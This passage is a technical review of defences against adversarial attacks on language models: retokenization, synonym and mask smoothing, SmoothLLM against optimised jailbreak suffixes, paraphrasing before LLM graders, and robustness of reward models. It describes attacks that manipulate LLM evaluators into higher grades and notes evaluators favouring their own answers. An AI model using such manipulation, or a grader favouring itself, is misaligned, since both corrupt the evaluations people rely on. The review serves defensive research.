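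Two further tests suggest why. Llama-3.1-8B repeated an oddly split word correctly more than 90% of the time, both before and after instruction tuning, so even the base model could identify the word. But when shown a real misspelling next to a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, both versions picked out the misspelling about as often as chance (48% and 56%). Zheng and colleagues conclude that models treat broken tokens as spelling mistakes. A base model continues a text in the same style and so produces more mistakes, while a chat model has learned to reply fluently however badly the user spells.

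If a model can't distinguish a broken token from a misspelling, retokenization should do more harm when the user wants help with spelling, a case the benchmarks don't test. The model may report mistakes that aren't there, even though the text still contains the right letters.

### Tasks where other tokens help

Canonical tokens hide a word's letters from the model, which makes some tasks needlessly hard. Zheng and colleagues built three such tasks and one on arithmetic, and tested Llama-3.1-8B on all four.

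| Task | Canonical | Alternative tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words to fit an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting 10-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The first three tasks used single-character tokens, while the arithmetic task grouped digits in threes from the right. Llama's tokenizer groups them from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, which are the billions, millions, thousands and units, as commas would separate them.

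A defence that breaks tokens at random would almost never produce that grouping, so the large gain in arithmetic does not support retokenizing benign inputs. On ordinary school mathematics, random splits lowered Llama's accuracy by 11.7 points. The gains from splitting text into single characters may not be general either. Zheng and colleagues chose tasks that seemed likely to benefit. On CUTE, an existing benchmark that tests models on the make-up of their tokens, single-character splitting lowered Llama's score from 68.0% to 52.7%.

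### Twenty-seven languages

English is an unusually easy case because tokenizers and training data contain so much of it. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (July 2026) repeats the experiment with six tasks in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7% of its original score on average, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Llama's loss was nearly twice the 12.3% that Zheng and colleagues found for the same model in English, but the tasks differ, so language may not account for the whole gap. Splitting the text into single characters raised the losses to 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively.

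The study links these losses to fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word in the canonical tokenization. Words in a language with a small share of the tokenizer's vocabulary are split into shorter tokens, and so into more of them. For four languages, the study fits a regression that predicts whether the model answers a science question correctly after random splitting, based on its result with canonical tokens and the question's fragmentation. The coefficient for fragmentation was −1.11 in English, −0.97 in Chinese, −0.15 in Italian and −0.14 in Basque. An increase of 0.1 tokens per word therefore lowers the odds of a correct answer by about 10% in English, but by only about 1.5% in Italian and Basque.

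Fragmentation can also limit the harm from retokenization, because few tokens are long enough to split. Qwen's tokenizer already cuts Telugu almost into single characters, and random splitting lowered Qwen's accuracy on the science questions only from 42.7% to 41.0%. Gemma, which has longer Telugu tokens, fell from 44.8% to 40.3%. The study excludes Telugu and several similar languages from its averages for this reason. It also acknowledges that it can't separate fragmentation from other causes, such as how much of a language the model saw in training.

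Splitting tokens makes the input longer, so the extra length might explain the harm. To test this, the study used alternative splits at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy still fell by an average of 2.8 points over 24 languages, ranging from almost no change in English and Chinese to 7.8 points in Hungarian. The study concludes that the loss "largely persists", but unrestricted splitting lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for what appears to be the same model, Qwen3-8B, so less than half of the loss remained. Length didn't necessarily cause the rest, because splits close to the canonical length also leave more of the original tokens intact.

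Larger models did better. On questions about a given passage, the loss fell from 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Current frontier models might lose even less, but neither study tested any.

### Short answers and multiple choice

The two studies disagree on which kind of task suffers more. The table shows the average share of the score lost to random splits.

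| Study | Model | Short answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| English, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7% | 14.4% |
| English, 2025 | OLMo-2-7B | 24.6% | 28.8% |
| 27 languages, 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.0% | 22.7% |
| 27 languages, 2026 | Qwen3-8B | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| 27 languages, 2026 | Gemma-3-12B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

Zheng and colleagues offer a plausible explanation that doesn't fit the 2026 results. They suggest that a model writing a longer answer soon has some of its own correctly tokenized text to build on, while a model that must reply with one letter has none.

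The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. The 2026 study has only two short-answer tasks, one of which is school mathematics, where a single misread number makes the answer wrong. The English study has nine, including several where scores barely fell, such as DROP, a reading comprehension test on which Qwen and Llama each lost less than one point. A developer would learn more by testing their own task than by relying on either study's average.

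### Training on varied tokens

Jain and colleagues suggested fine-tuning models on broken tokens so that the models could still refuse harmful requests. The 2026 study tried a version of this aimed at ordinary accuracy. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions and tested it on science questions in all the languages. In the most thorough version, each training question appeared 30 times, in tokens ranging from canonical to single characters. A control repeated each question 30 times in canonical tokens.

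| Training | Accuracy, canonical | Accuracy, random splits | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Training on varied tokens raised accuracy on randomly split questions by 3 points, but training on the canonical copies also produced nearly 2 of those points. Splitting still removed the same share of accuracy as before training. The study overstates this result when it calls its method an effective remedy for sensitivity to tokenization. The trained model is better at science questions however they are tokenized, but a retokenization defence would still lower its accuracy by about as much.

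### Losing essential words

Token substitution can remove information that the model needs. If a defence alters each word independently with probability q, and a question depends on k essential words, then

P(all essential words survive) = (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.1 and ten essential words, the chance that all ten survive is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance is 59% with five essential words and 12% with twenty.

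A reader can often recover an altered word from context, as in "The capital of Fra#ce". Context rarely helps with a number, an unfamiliar name or the word "not", but some texts repeat their message so often that no single word is essential. The harm to benign inputs therefore depends on how much the text repeats itself as well as on q.

Most defences of this kind reduce the risk through randomized smoothing, which means running the model on several altered copies of the input and taking a vote.

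### Replacing words with synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) describes an early token-substitution defence for text classifiers. It counters attacks that change a classifier's label by swapping words for synonyms. The defence makes copies of the input, replacing each word in each copy with one picked at random from a set of up to K words with similar meanings. It then returns the label the classifier gives to the most copies.

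The appeal of SAFER is that it can come with a proof. Two synonyms have largely the same set of replacements, so an attacker who swaps one for the other hardly changes the range of copies the classifier might receive. Let o be the smallest share of a word's replacement set that it has in common with the set of any of its synonyms. If the attacker can change R words, each label's share of the votes can move by at most

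maximum shift = 1 − o_1 × o_2 × … × o_R

where the product runs over the R words with the smallest overlaps. If the winning label leads by more than twice this amount, no such attack can change the result. Suppose the vote is 80% to 20% and the attacker may change five words, each with an overlap of 0.98. The maximum shift is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 0.10, and the lead of 0.60 is safe. With overlaps of 0.90 the maximum shift is 0.41, and there is no guarantee.

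Larger replacement sets overlap more, but they also include words further in meaning from the original. A chain of synonyms can lead from "good" through "fine" to "thin". Ye and colleagues measured the effect on IMDB film reviews, which a small classifier labelled as positive or negative.

| Largest set size (K) | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy guaranteed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
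| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Increasing the number of possible replacements from 20 to 100 barely reduced the classifier's performance on benign reviews, partly because Ye and colleagues trained it on altered reviews and partly because a film review usually expresses its opinion many times. Beyond 100 replacements, the distant synonyms begin to erase the opinion.

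SAFER also treats every word in a synonym set as equally likely. *Text-CRS* (2023) criticises this because some synonyms are much closer to the original than others, and proposes choosing close ones more often. SAFER's guarantee holds only for synonyms in a table the defender knows, an assumption *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) calls unrealistic.

### Masking most of the words

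RanMASK (Zeng et al., 2021) hides a random selection of words in each copy and again takes a vote, so it doesn't need a table of synonyms. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the idea to search rankings, explains that an attacker's few altered words are unlikely to all remain visible, and that some of them alone are usually not enough to fool the model. If the defence masks 90% of the words and the attacker has changed five, then 0.9^5, or 59%, of the copies will contain none of the changed words.

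*MaskPure* (2024) reports RanMASK's accuracy on AG News, where the task is to sort short news items by topic. The last column gives the largest number of words that can be changed with the model's answer still provably correct on more than half of the texts.

| Words masked | Accuracy | Changed words withstood |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 |

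Texts in AG News average about 44 words, so at the highest rate each copy keeps only four or five. Accuracy above 90% shows that a classifier needs very little of a news item to recognise its topic. A question such as "Which of these drugs should not be taken with alcohol?" would rarely keep its meaning if it were treated the same way.

Even on this easy task, *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) found that RanMASK lost more accuracy on benign inputs than rival defences did. Lowering the masking rate from 90% to 30% recovered some of that accuracy, but masking fewer words leaves more of the attacker's words in the input.

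Voting may also weaken the protection. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports that a classifier with random masking tended to resist attacks best with a single masked copy, and less well as more copies were added. It argues that much of the apparent robustness came from confusing the attacker's search. With one copy, the verdict varies at random between attempts, so the attacker can't tell which edits help. Averaging over many copies makes the verdicts steadier for attackers as well as for honest users.

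### Random characters and chat models

SmoothLLM, from Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, applies the idea to chat models and optimised suffixes. It works in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and replace a random q% of the characters in each with random characters.
2. Have the model reply to every copy.
3. Have a program judge whether each reply is a successful attack, and take a majority vote.
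4. Return one of the replies that agree with the majority, chosen at random.

Changing a small share of characters damages many words. If each character changes with a probability of 5%, a five-letter word has a 0.95^5, or 77%, chance of staying intact, so nearly a quarter of such words are damaged. At 20%, two thirds of them are damaged. At that rate, Robey and colleagues often got the reply that the question was "a series of unrelated words and symbols", and an honest user could get the same reply.

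They tested benign accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). These are the results for Llama 2 with 5% of the characters replaced:

| Benchmark | No defence | 2 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 76.7% | 55.1% | 62.1% | 64.3% | 50% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.8% | 24.8% | 23.2% | 24.8% | 25% |

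Going from 2 copies to 20 recovered about 43% of the lost accuracy on PIQA but none on OpenBookQA. The undefended model scored less than 9 points above guessing on OpenBookQA, and the defence removed that entire lead, although Robey and colleagues describe the defended and undefended scores as particularly close. Replacing only 2% of the characters did much less harm on this benchmark, with scores between 31.4% and 32.4%. Replacing one continuous stretch of text also did less harm than scattering the changes, probably because it damages fewer words. With 5% of the characters replaced in this way and 20 copies, Llama 2 scored 70.3% on PIQA.

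A later test found larger losses on open-ended instructions. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared SmoothLLM with defences that use a language model to rewrite copies of the prompt in various ways. The test used 200 AlpacaEval instructions and a second benchmark that checks whether replies obey requirements such as "all lower case". The figures below are for Vicuna-13B.

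| How the copies differ from the prompt | AlpacaEval win rate | Requirements met | Success of optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.9% | 46.8% | 100% |
| Random characters (SmoothLLM) | 58.7% | 18.7% | 0% |
| Synonyms chosen by an LLM | 74.5% | 37.8% | 10% |
| Spelling corrected by an LLM | 81.9% | 42.9% | 14% |
| Type of rewriting chosen for each prompt | 84.4% | 44.2% | 2% |

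Random characters also lowered the win rate of GPT-3.5, a stronger model, from 92.7% to 77.6%, and the share of requirements it met from 60.8% to 38.3%. These results call for caution because they come from a paper that proposes a rival defence. However, Robey co-wrote both that paper and the SmoothLLM paper, so a careless use of SmoothLLM seems unlikely.

Rewrites that preserve meaning did clearly less harm. Spelling correction leaves a normal prompt almost unchanged but alters much of a gibberish suffix. In the last row, a small trained model chooses the type of rewrite, and it tends to pick spelling correction for ordinary prompts and summarization for attacks. With 200 prompts, the remaining 2.5-point loss on AlpacaEval could be due to chance.

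### What voting can recover

Whether voting helps depends on the errors the model makes on damaged copies. Take a yes-or-no question with ten essential words, each altered with a probability of 0.1, and suppose the model answers correctly whenever all ten are unchanged. The table gives the probability that the majority answer is correct if the model guesses at random on damaged copies, and if it always answers them wrongly.

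| Copies | Damaged copies produce random guesses | Damaged copies produce the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 35% |
| 5 | 80% | 23% |
| 21 | 95% | 8% |

If the damaged copies err at random, their votes cancel out and the 35% of copies that are intact decide the result, but if they tend to give the same wrong answer, adding copies makes the result worse. A model that can't make out the question may well keep choosing the same option, such as the one that sounds most plausible by itself. This could be why extra copies helped on PIQA but not on OpenBookQA, though Robey and colleagues didn't examine the individual errors.

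Voting also requires answers that a program can count, such as labels or exam options. Essays don't work because two are almost never identical. On open-ended prompts, SmoothLLM votes only on whether the replies are successful attacks, then returns a reply to one damaged copy of the prompt. If that copy lost the words "in all lower case", the reply will probably not be in lower case, no matter how many other copies kept those words. Using more copies makes the defence more expensive to run without improving the reply.

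One way to avoid this harm is to use the altered copies only to detect attacks and to answer the original prompt if there are none. Robey and colleagues tried a variant that returns the reply to the original prompt unless the attack succeeds on every copy. It matched the undefended model's performance on benign instructions. As they describe it, however, the variant would also return the reply to the original prompt when altering the copies had disabled an attack, which would give the attacker the reply they wanted. They report attack success rates of 0 to 2% for optimised suffixes, so the procedure they ran presumably differed from the description. A safer rule would answer the original prompt only if the copies showed no sign of an attack. The harm to benign inputs would then depend mainly on false alarms, as it does when a defence paraphrases only suspicious inputs.

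## What happens when rewriting is combined with an LLM evaluator?

Rewriting and LLM evaluators are used together in two situations. A platform that grades submissions automatically may rewrite each one before the evaluator reads it, in case it contains an attack. Researchers also often use an LLM evaluator to measure how much harm a rewrite did. In both situations, the evaluator's sensitivity to wording affects the result.

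### Rewriting the text to be graded

A good paraphrase of a question leaves the right answer unchanged, but paraphrasing a text to be graded can change the grade it deserves, because the wording is part of what the evaluator is grading. Suppose a translator translates the French "Il a 30 ans" as "He has 30 years". A paraphraser will probably correct this to "He is 30 years old". The evaluator then rightly gives the paraphrase full marks, even though the translator's own version was wrong.

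A paraphraser that can't see the French source can fix only the errors that are noticeable in the English. If the translator had written "He is 13 years old", the paraphrase would keep the mistake. Paraphrasing therefore tends to remove language errors and keep errors of meaning, which changes what the grade measures. It also narrows the differences between texts. If one translation has ten language errors and another has two, and the paraphraser fixes 80% of them in each, the gap shrinks from 8 errors to 1.6. An evaluator with some randomness in its scores will then rank the two wrongly more often.

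LLMs can make such repairs. *North Small Translate* (2026) used a stronger LLM to correct draft translations, and built training data from the corrections that scored higher than the drafts. That LLM had the source text and instructions to improve the draft, so a paraphraser would repair less.

Rewriting also raises scores when it adds nothing of value. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), LLMs rewrote 60 papers from a machine-learning conference, and LLM reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Most of the added content was invented, such as interpretations that the experiments did not support. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), polishing had a smaller effect, raising the average score of human-written papers from 5.69 to 5.94.

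Neither study tested a defence, and a paraphraser told to preserve meaning might raise scores less. If it raised every score equally, rankings would stay the same, but a fixed pass mark would be easier to reach. An equal rise is unlikely, because text that already reads like an LLM's output has less to gain from being rewritten by one. The defence would then favour some authors over others.

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that paraphrasing submissions before an LLM reviewed them partly undid manipulation that relied on word choice.

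### Changing two words

Even a very small rewrite can change an evaluator's verdicts. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) rewrote answers to make it harder for evaluators to recognise and favour their own. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a reason for each choice. An evaluator then compared its own answer with another model's when exactly one of the two was correct. Mahbub and Feng ran each comparison in both orders and discarded inconsistent verdicts.

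A third model then replaced two words in the evaluator's own answer with synonyms. When that answer was wrong, four additional evaluators chose the correct answer 3 to 7 percentage points more often than before. Mistral-Small-24B, for example, went from 26.8% to 33.5%.

This figure alone proves little, because in these cases anything that makes the evaluator's own answer less attractive raises accuracy, including damage to the answer. Mahbub and Feng therefore ran three checks. Evaluators with no answer of their own in the comparison reacted much less to the same synonyms. Human annotators compared 500 pairs of original and altered answers blind and found no difference in quality. When the researchers included cases where the evaluator's own answer was correct, overall accuracy rose for six of the nine evaluators and fell for three, with changes between −2.8 and +5.4 points.

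A fuller rewrite had the opposite effect. When the evaluator paraphrased its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in its own style, it favoured its own wrong answers more. Mahbub and Feng think that, with the difference in style gone, the evaluator chose the answer it agreed with. The evaluator may also have damaged the correct answer while paraphrasing it. Either way, a platform that uses the same model to paraphrase and evaluate answers takes a risk.

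It is unclear how much of this is self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applies a correction to the usual measure. On a mathematics benchmark, the correction lowered the measured self-preference of five models from a range of 16% to 47% to a range of −7% to 19%.

### Eight defences in front of an evaluator

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of defences for evaluators. Its test framework, RobustJudge, covers 15 attacks and 8 defences. The attacker alters a poor answer to get a better grade, using either fixed templates or an automated search. The defences include retokenization but not paraphrasing.

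The table shows the results on machine translation, averaged over six translation directions. The row for no defence follows from the reported reductions in attack success. (The reduction for the structured format implies a slightly higher starting point, 66.30%.)

| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Benign utility retained | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.73% | 100% | 29.87% |
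| Having an LLM check for attacks | 27.33% | 66.67% | 30.33% |
| Delimiters around the text | 61.10% | 93.40% | 33.85% |
| Warning in the instructions | 61.79% | 92.97% | 34.41% |
| Instructions repeated after the text | 63.81% | 92.20% | 35.80% |
| Structured format that separates text from instructions | 59.81% | 84.10% | 37.86% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 21.68% | 40.00% | 40.84% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.71% | 43.33% | 42.19% |
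| Retokenization | 16.79% | 29.67% | 43.56% |

Retokenization stopped the most attacks but also reduced benign utility the most. Delimiters kept nearly all the benign utility, but slightly more attacks succeeded with them than without them.

Retokenization did far more harm here than it does on most ordinary tasks. A likely reason is that models tend to treat broken tokens as spelling mistakes, and an evaluator grading a translation should mark it down for bad spelling. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

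"Benign utility" also has two meanings in the table. For the three detectors (the LLM check and the two perplexity filters), it is the share of benign texts that they accept. For the other defences, it measures how little the defence changes the evaluator's scores on clean texts. Equal percentages don't mean equal harm, because a rejected text can go to a human marker, while a wrong score from a retokenized text may go unnoticed. An unchanged score may also have been wrong before the defence was applied.

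The detectors' figures are also imprecise. Their acceptance rates, and how much those rates vary across the six directions, are consistent with a test of only ten benign texts per direction. If the test used 60 texts in all, the true rate behind the LLM check's 67% could be anywhere from about 54% to 77%.

### How much weight attacks should get

The combined risk in the table is a simple average:

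combined risk = (attacks that still succeed + benign utility lost) / 2

For retokenization, the combined risk is (16.79 + 70.33) / 2 = 43.56. Li and colleagues conclude that the LLM check offers the best balance, since it has the lowest combined risk of the eight defences. But using no defence has a slightly lower combined risk than the LLM check, at 59.73 / 2 = 29.87.

The equal weights are arbitrary, so it is more useful to ask which weights would favour each option. If attacks get weight w and lost utility gets 1 − w, retokenization beats the LLM check when

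16.79w + 70.33(1 − w) < 27.33w + 33.33(1 − w)

This simplifies to 37.00(1 − w) < 10.54w, so w must be above about 0.78. By the same calculation, the LLM check beats having no defence when w is above about 0.51. Below that, having no defence is best. None of the other defences is best at any weight.

The weight depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose one submission in 100 contains an attack. Retokenization would then be the best choice only if a successful attack did about 350 times as much harm as the loss of one benign grade. For the LLM check, the ratio would have to be about 100. Ratios might be that high in a prize competition with one winner, but probably not in routine homework marking.

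### Changing the instructions instead

A platform can also change the evaluator's prompt instead of rewriting the submission. RobustJudge tests this by having the evaluator compare a manipulated poor translation with a good reference translation. Under one attack, Mistral-7B failed to choose the reference in 96% of comparisons with one widely used prompt and in 38% with another. A prompt that Li and colleagues optimised against this attack cut the rate to 14%.

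They write that the optimised prompt consistently outperforms the existing ones, but it did worse than two of them on OpenChat-3.5, the model they used to optimise it. Averaged over three attacks, OpenChat-3.5 failed 6.1% of the time with the optimised prompt, compared with 2.1% and 3.1% with the two standard prompts.

Defensive instructions can also harm the grading of benign inputs. In *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), GPT-4o graded how relevant passages were to a search query. Telling GPT-4o to give low scores to passages with malicious or unrelated content made attacks less successful, but also moved its grades further from those of human annotators.

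### Reward models and reworded answers

Reward models face the same problem, and the effect of rewording has been easier to isolate in them. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. The changes should not affect which answer is better. They then measured how often ten leading reward models still gave the better answer the higher score.

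The changes fall into three groups. Some insert the text into a fixed template, for example by adding quotation marks. Others imitate natural variation, such as paraphrases, typing errors and look-alike letters from other alphabets. The rest target particular subjects, such as code or mathematics. Most affect both answers in the same way. Wu and colleagues compare rankings instead of raw scores because a change such as extra quotation marks could reasonably lower both scores.

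The table shows the accuracy (%) of four of the models before and after some of the changes. The starting figures vary because each change applies to a different part of the benchmark.

| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Reward 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 85 → 82 | 93 → 92 |
| One word deleted | 91 → 89 | 88 → 86 | 83 → 79 | 92 → 90 |
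| Typing errors in 30% of words | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-70B | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Translation to Spanish and back, five times | 90 → 75 | 88 → 74 | 83 → 70 | 92 → 79 |
| Lookalike letters | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| Misleading comments (code) | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

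Guessing would score 50%. The misleading comments label each line of the better program "bad" and each line of the worse one "good", so that row measures resistance to false labels more than resistance to rewording. The mathematics row is more informative. In RewardBench, the better solution always gives its final result in one format and the worse solution in another. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, three of the four models lost between 14 and 22 points, so they had evidently relied on the format.

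Larger models were not reliably more robust to the changes. Seven of the ten models output a score directly, and the most accurate of these also lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

The 70B model lost 10 points when the answers were paraphrased, but only 2 when nearly a third of the words had typing errors. Fragility alone doesn't easily explain this, because text full of typing errors is further from normal text than a fluent paraphrase is. The paraphraser may have narrowed the real difference between the answers by improving the worse one or damaging the better one, whereas typing errors harm both about equally. Wu and colleagues made only small-scale manual checks of whether the paraphrases kept the meaning, so their figures probably reflect both changes in the answers' content and the model's sensitivity to wording.

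### Training for equal scores

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase the same score. For a prompt x, an answer y with human score s, and a paraphrase y′, training minimises the average of

(R(x, y) − s)² + α × (R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²

where R is the model's score. The first term penalises wrong scores and the second penalises unequal ones. In the main experiments, α is 10, so equality counts for a lot. Suppose the human score is 3, and the model gives the answer a 3 and its paraphrase a 2. The penalty is 0 + 10 = 10. If the model gave both a 2, the penalty would be only 1, even though the original answer now has the wrong score.

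The results show this trade-off. The table gives accuracy on the original pairs and on the changed ones.

| Type of question | Ordinary training | Equal-score training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues highlight that the accuracy gap between original and changed pairs on difficult chat shrank by about half, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But more than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy on the changed pairs rose by only 3.6 points. On safety questions, the new model was less accurate on both the original and changed pairs.

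Training on paraphrases helped with other kinds of change, which is useful because nobody can list every possible change in advance. But it didn't always help with paraphrases themselves. On difficult chat, the loss from paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points.

Training an evaluator to give a text and its paraphrase the same score also assumes that both deserve the same score. If the paraphraser fixes faults, the evaluator learns to overlook them, so an evaluator of translations trained this way could stop noticing clumsy English. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that a paraphrase may accidentally change the content.

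Their own method, Crome, avoids paraphrases. It takes two existing answers and pairs them with an unrelated question, for which both are useless, and trains the model to score them equally. Other training pairs differ in one real quality, such as factual accuracy, and teach the model which differences should count. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench, which had not been released, and compared three versions of a 9-billion-parameter model:

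| Training | RewardBench | Rebuilt reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% |
| An earlier robust method (RRM) | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% |

Crome improved accuracy on both benchmarks, so robustness to rewording doesn't have to reduce accuracy on the original texts. Its accuracy was still 17 points lower on the reworded texts than on the originals.

### Measuring manipulation by subtraction

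An attack may change a text's real quality as well as the evaluator's opinion of it. RobustJudge tries to separate the two by subtracting the change in a second, reference-based score:

manipulation = 0.1 × (change in the evaluator's score) − (change in the reference-based score)

The evaluator's score is out of 10, so the factor of 0.1 puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. For translations and summaries, the second score comes from BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a text with a reference. For code, it comes from CodeBLEU, which combines word overlap with program structure. In pointwise grading, an attack counts as successful if the result is above zero.

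The trouble is that a harmless rewrite can also give a positive result. Suppose a paraphraser changes "She declined the offer" to "She turned the offer down", and the reference uses "declined". The evaluator finds the new version more natural and raises its score from 6 to 7, a change of 0.10. The reference-based score falls from 0.70 to 0.65 because the wording has moved away from the reference. The result is

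0.10 − (−0.05) = 0.15

so the rewrite counts as a successful manipulation. It would count even if the evaluator's score had stayed at 6, because 0 − (−0.05) is also above zero.

The two scores also measure quality in different units. If a real improvement should raise the evaluator's score by one point (0.10) but raises BLEURT by only 0.05, the formula counts the other 0.05 as manipulation. If a rewrite makes a text much worse, and lowers the evaluator's score by 0.10 and BLEURT by 0.20, the formula again gives +0.10, even though the evaluator marked the text down.

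Li and colleagues checked their reference-based scores against people. On 200 outputs, BLEURT had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human ratings of correctness. That shows it can be used to separate good texts from bad ones, but the formula depends on small differences between two versions of the same text, which is a harder test. For code, they did check the direction of changes. In 113 pairs, the main code was intact and people judged that it worked as well as before. CodeBLEU also indicated no change in 87 of these pairs (77%), but wrongly indicated a change in the other 26.

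A success threshold of zero makes these errors matter more, because random variation alone would put many harmless rewrites above it. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time by this definition, but the average manipulation was only 0.12, or about one point out of ten. Some other effects are far too large to be noise, such as the average of 0.86 for one attack on GPT-OSS-120B. It would be fairer to score harmless paraphrases with the same formula and count an attack as successful only if it scores higher than, say, 95% of them.

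### Measuring benign cost by win rate

Earlier sections often measure the harm to benign inputs as a fall in win rate, which also comes from an LLM evaluator. A defence can change the style of a model's answers. For example, a paraphraser might drop a request for a table, or a model might answer a garbled prompt more briefly. The evaluator's style bias will then distort the measured harm.

Suppose an evaluator compares answers with and without the defence, and chooses the defended answer with probability σ(Δr + ΔB). Here Δr is the change in real quality and ΔB is the change in the evaluator's bias towards the answer's style.

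| Change in quality (Δr) | Change in style bonus (ΔB) | Win rate of the defended model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | −0.4 | 40% |
| −0.4 | 0 | 40% |
| −0.4 | +0.4 | 50% |

In the second row, a harmless defence appears to cause a 10-point drop, and in the last row a harmful one appears to cause no drop. Correcting for length would help only if length were the style feature that changed.

The choice of comparison model can also hide the harm a defence does. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) re-examined StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that retrain the model rather than rewrite its input. The original studies had compared models with and without the defence against text-davinci-003, an old and much weaker model, and found similar win rates. Jia and colleagues instead compared each defended model directly with its undefended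 version.

| Model (Llama-3-8B) | Win rate against the undefended model | Seven language tasks | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 50% by definition | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| With StruQ | 21.6% | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| With SecAlign | 36.4% | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The difference between the defended and undefended models is hard to see against a weak opponent, because both beat it nearly every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the defended model wins 36.4% of comparisons with the undefended one, a 95% win rate against a weak opponent would fall only to about 92% with the defence.

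The two kinds of measurement also rank the defences differently. StruQ had the worse win rate but the smaller loss on the seven language tasks. Style bias could explain this, though Jia and colleagues didn't test for it. Another possible reason is that two of the seven tasks use word-overlap scores, which can fall when only the format of a reply changes.

Wu and colleagues' results show how hard it is to rule out such effects. They used their reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt, and had Llama-3-70B compare the picks. The equal-score model's picks won up to 59% of the time. To check for length bias, they repeated the comparison on pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, and the win rates in three settings were 58%, 57% and 52%. But each figure came from only 100 to 250 pairs, so chance could move it by 6 to 10 points. The check also didn't cover any style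 feature other than length.

### A better test

A more reliable way to measure harm to benign inputs is to run the same inputs with and without the defence, then count how many results change from correct to incorrect and how many change from incorrect to correct. Where possible, the tasks should have answers that a program can check, so that an evaluator's style bias doesn't affect the result.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that, on 1,000 questions, a defence turns 40 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. The net loss is 3 points, with a standard error of

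√(40 + 10 − (40 − 10)²/1000) / 1000 ≈ 0.7 points

If the researcher used a different set of 1,000 questions for each condition and accuracy was about 80%, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, so a loss of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

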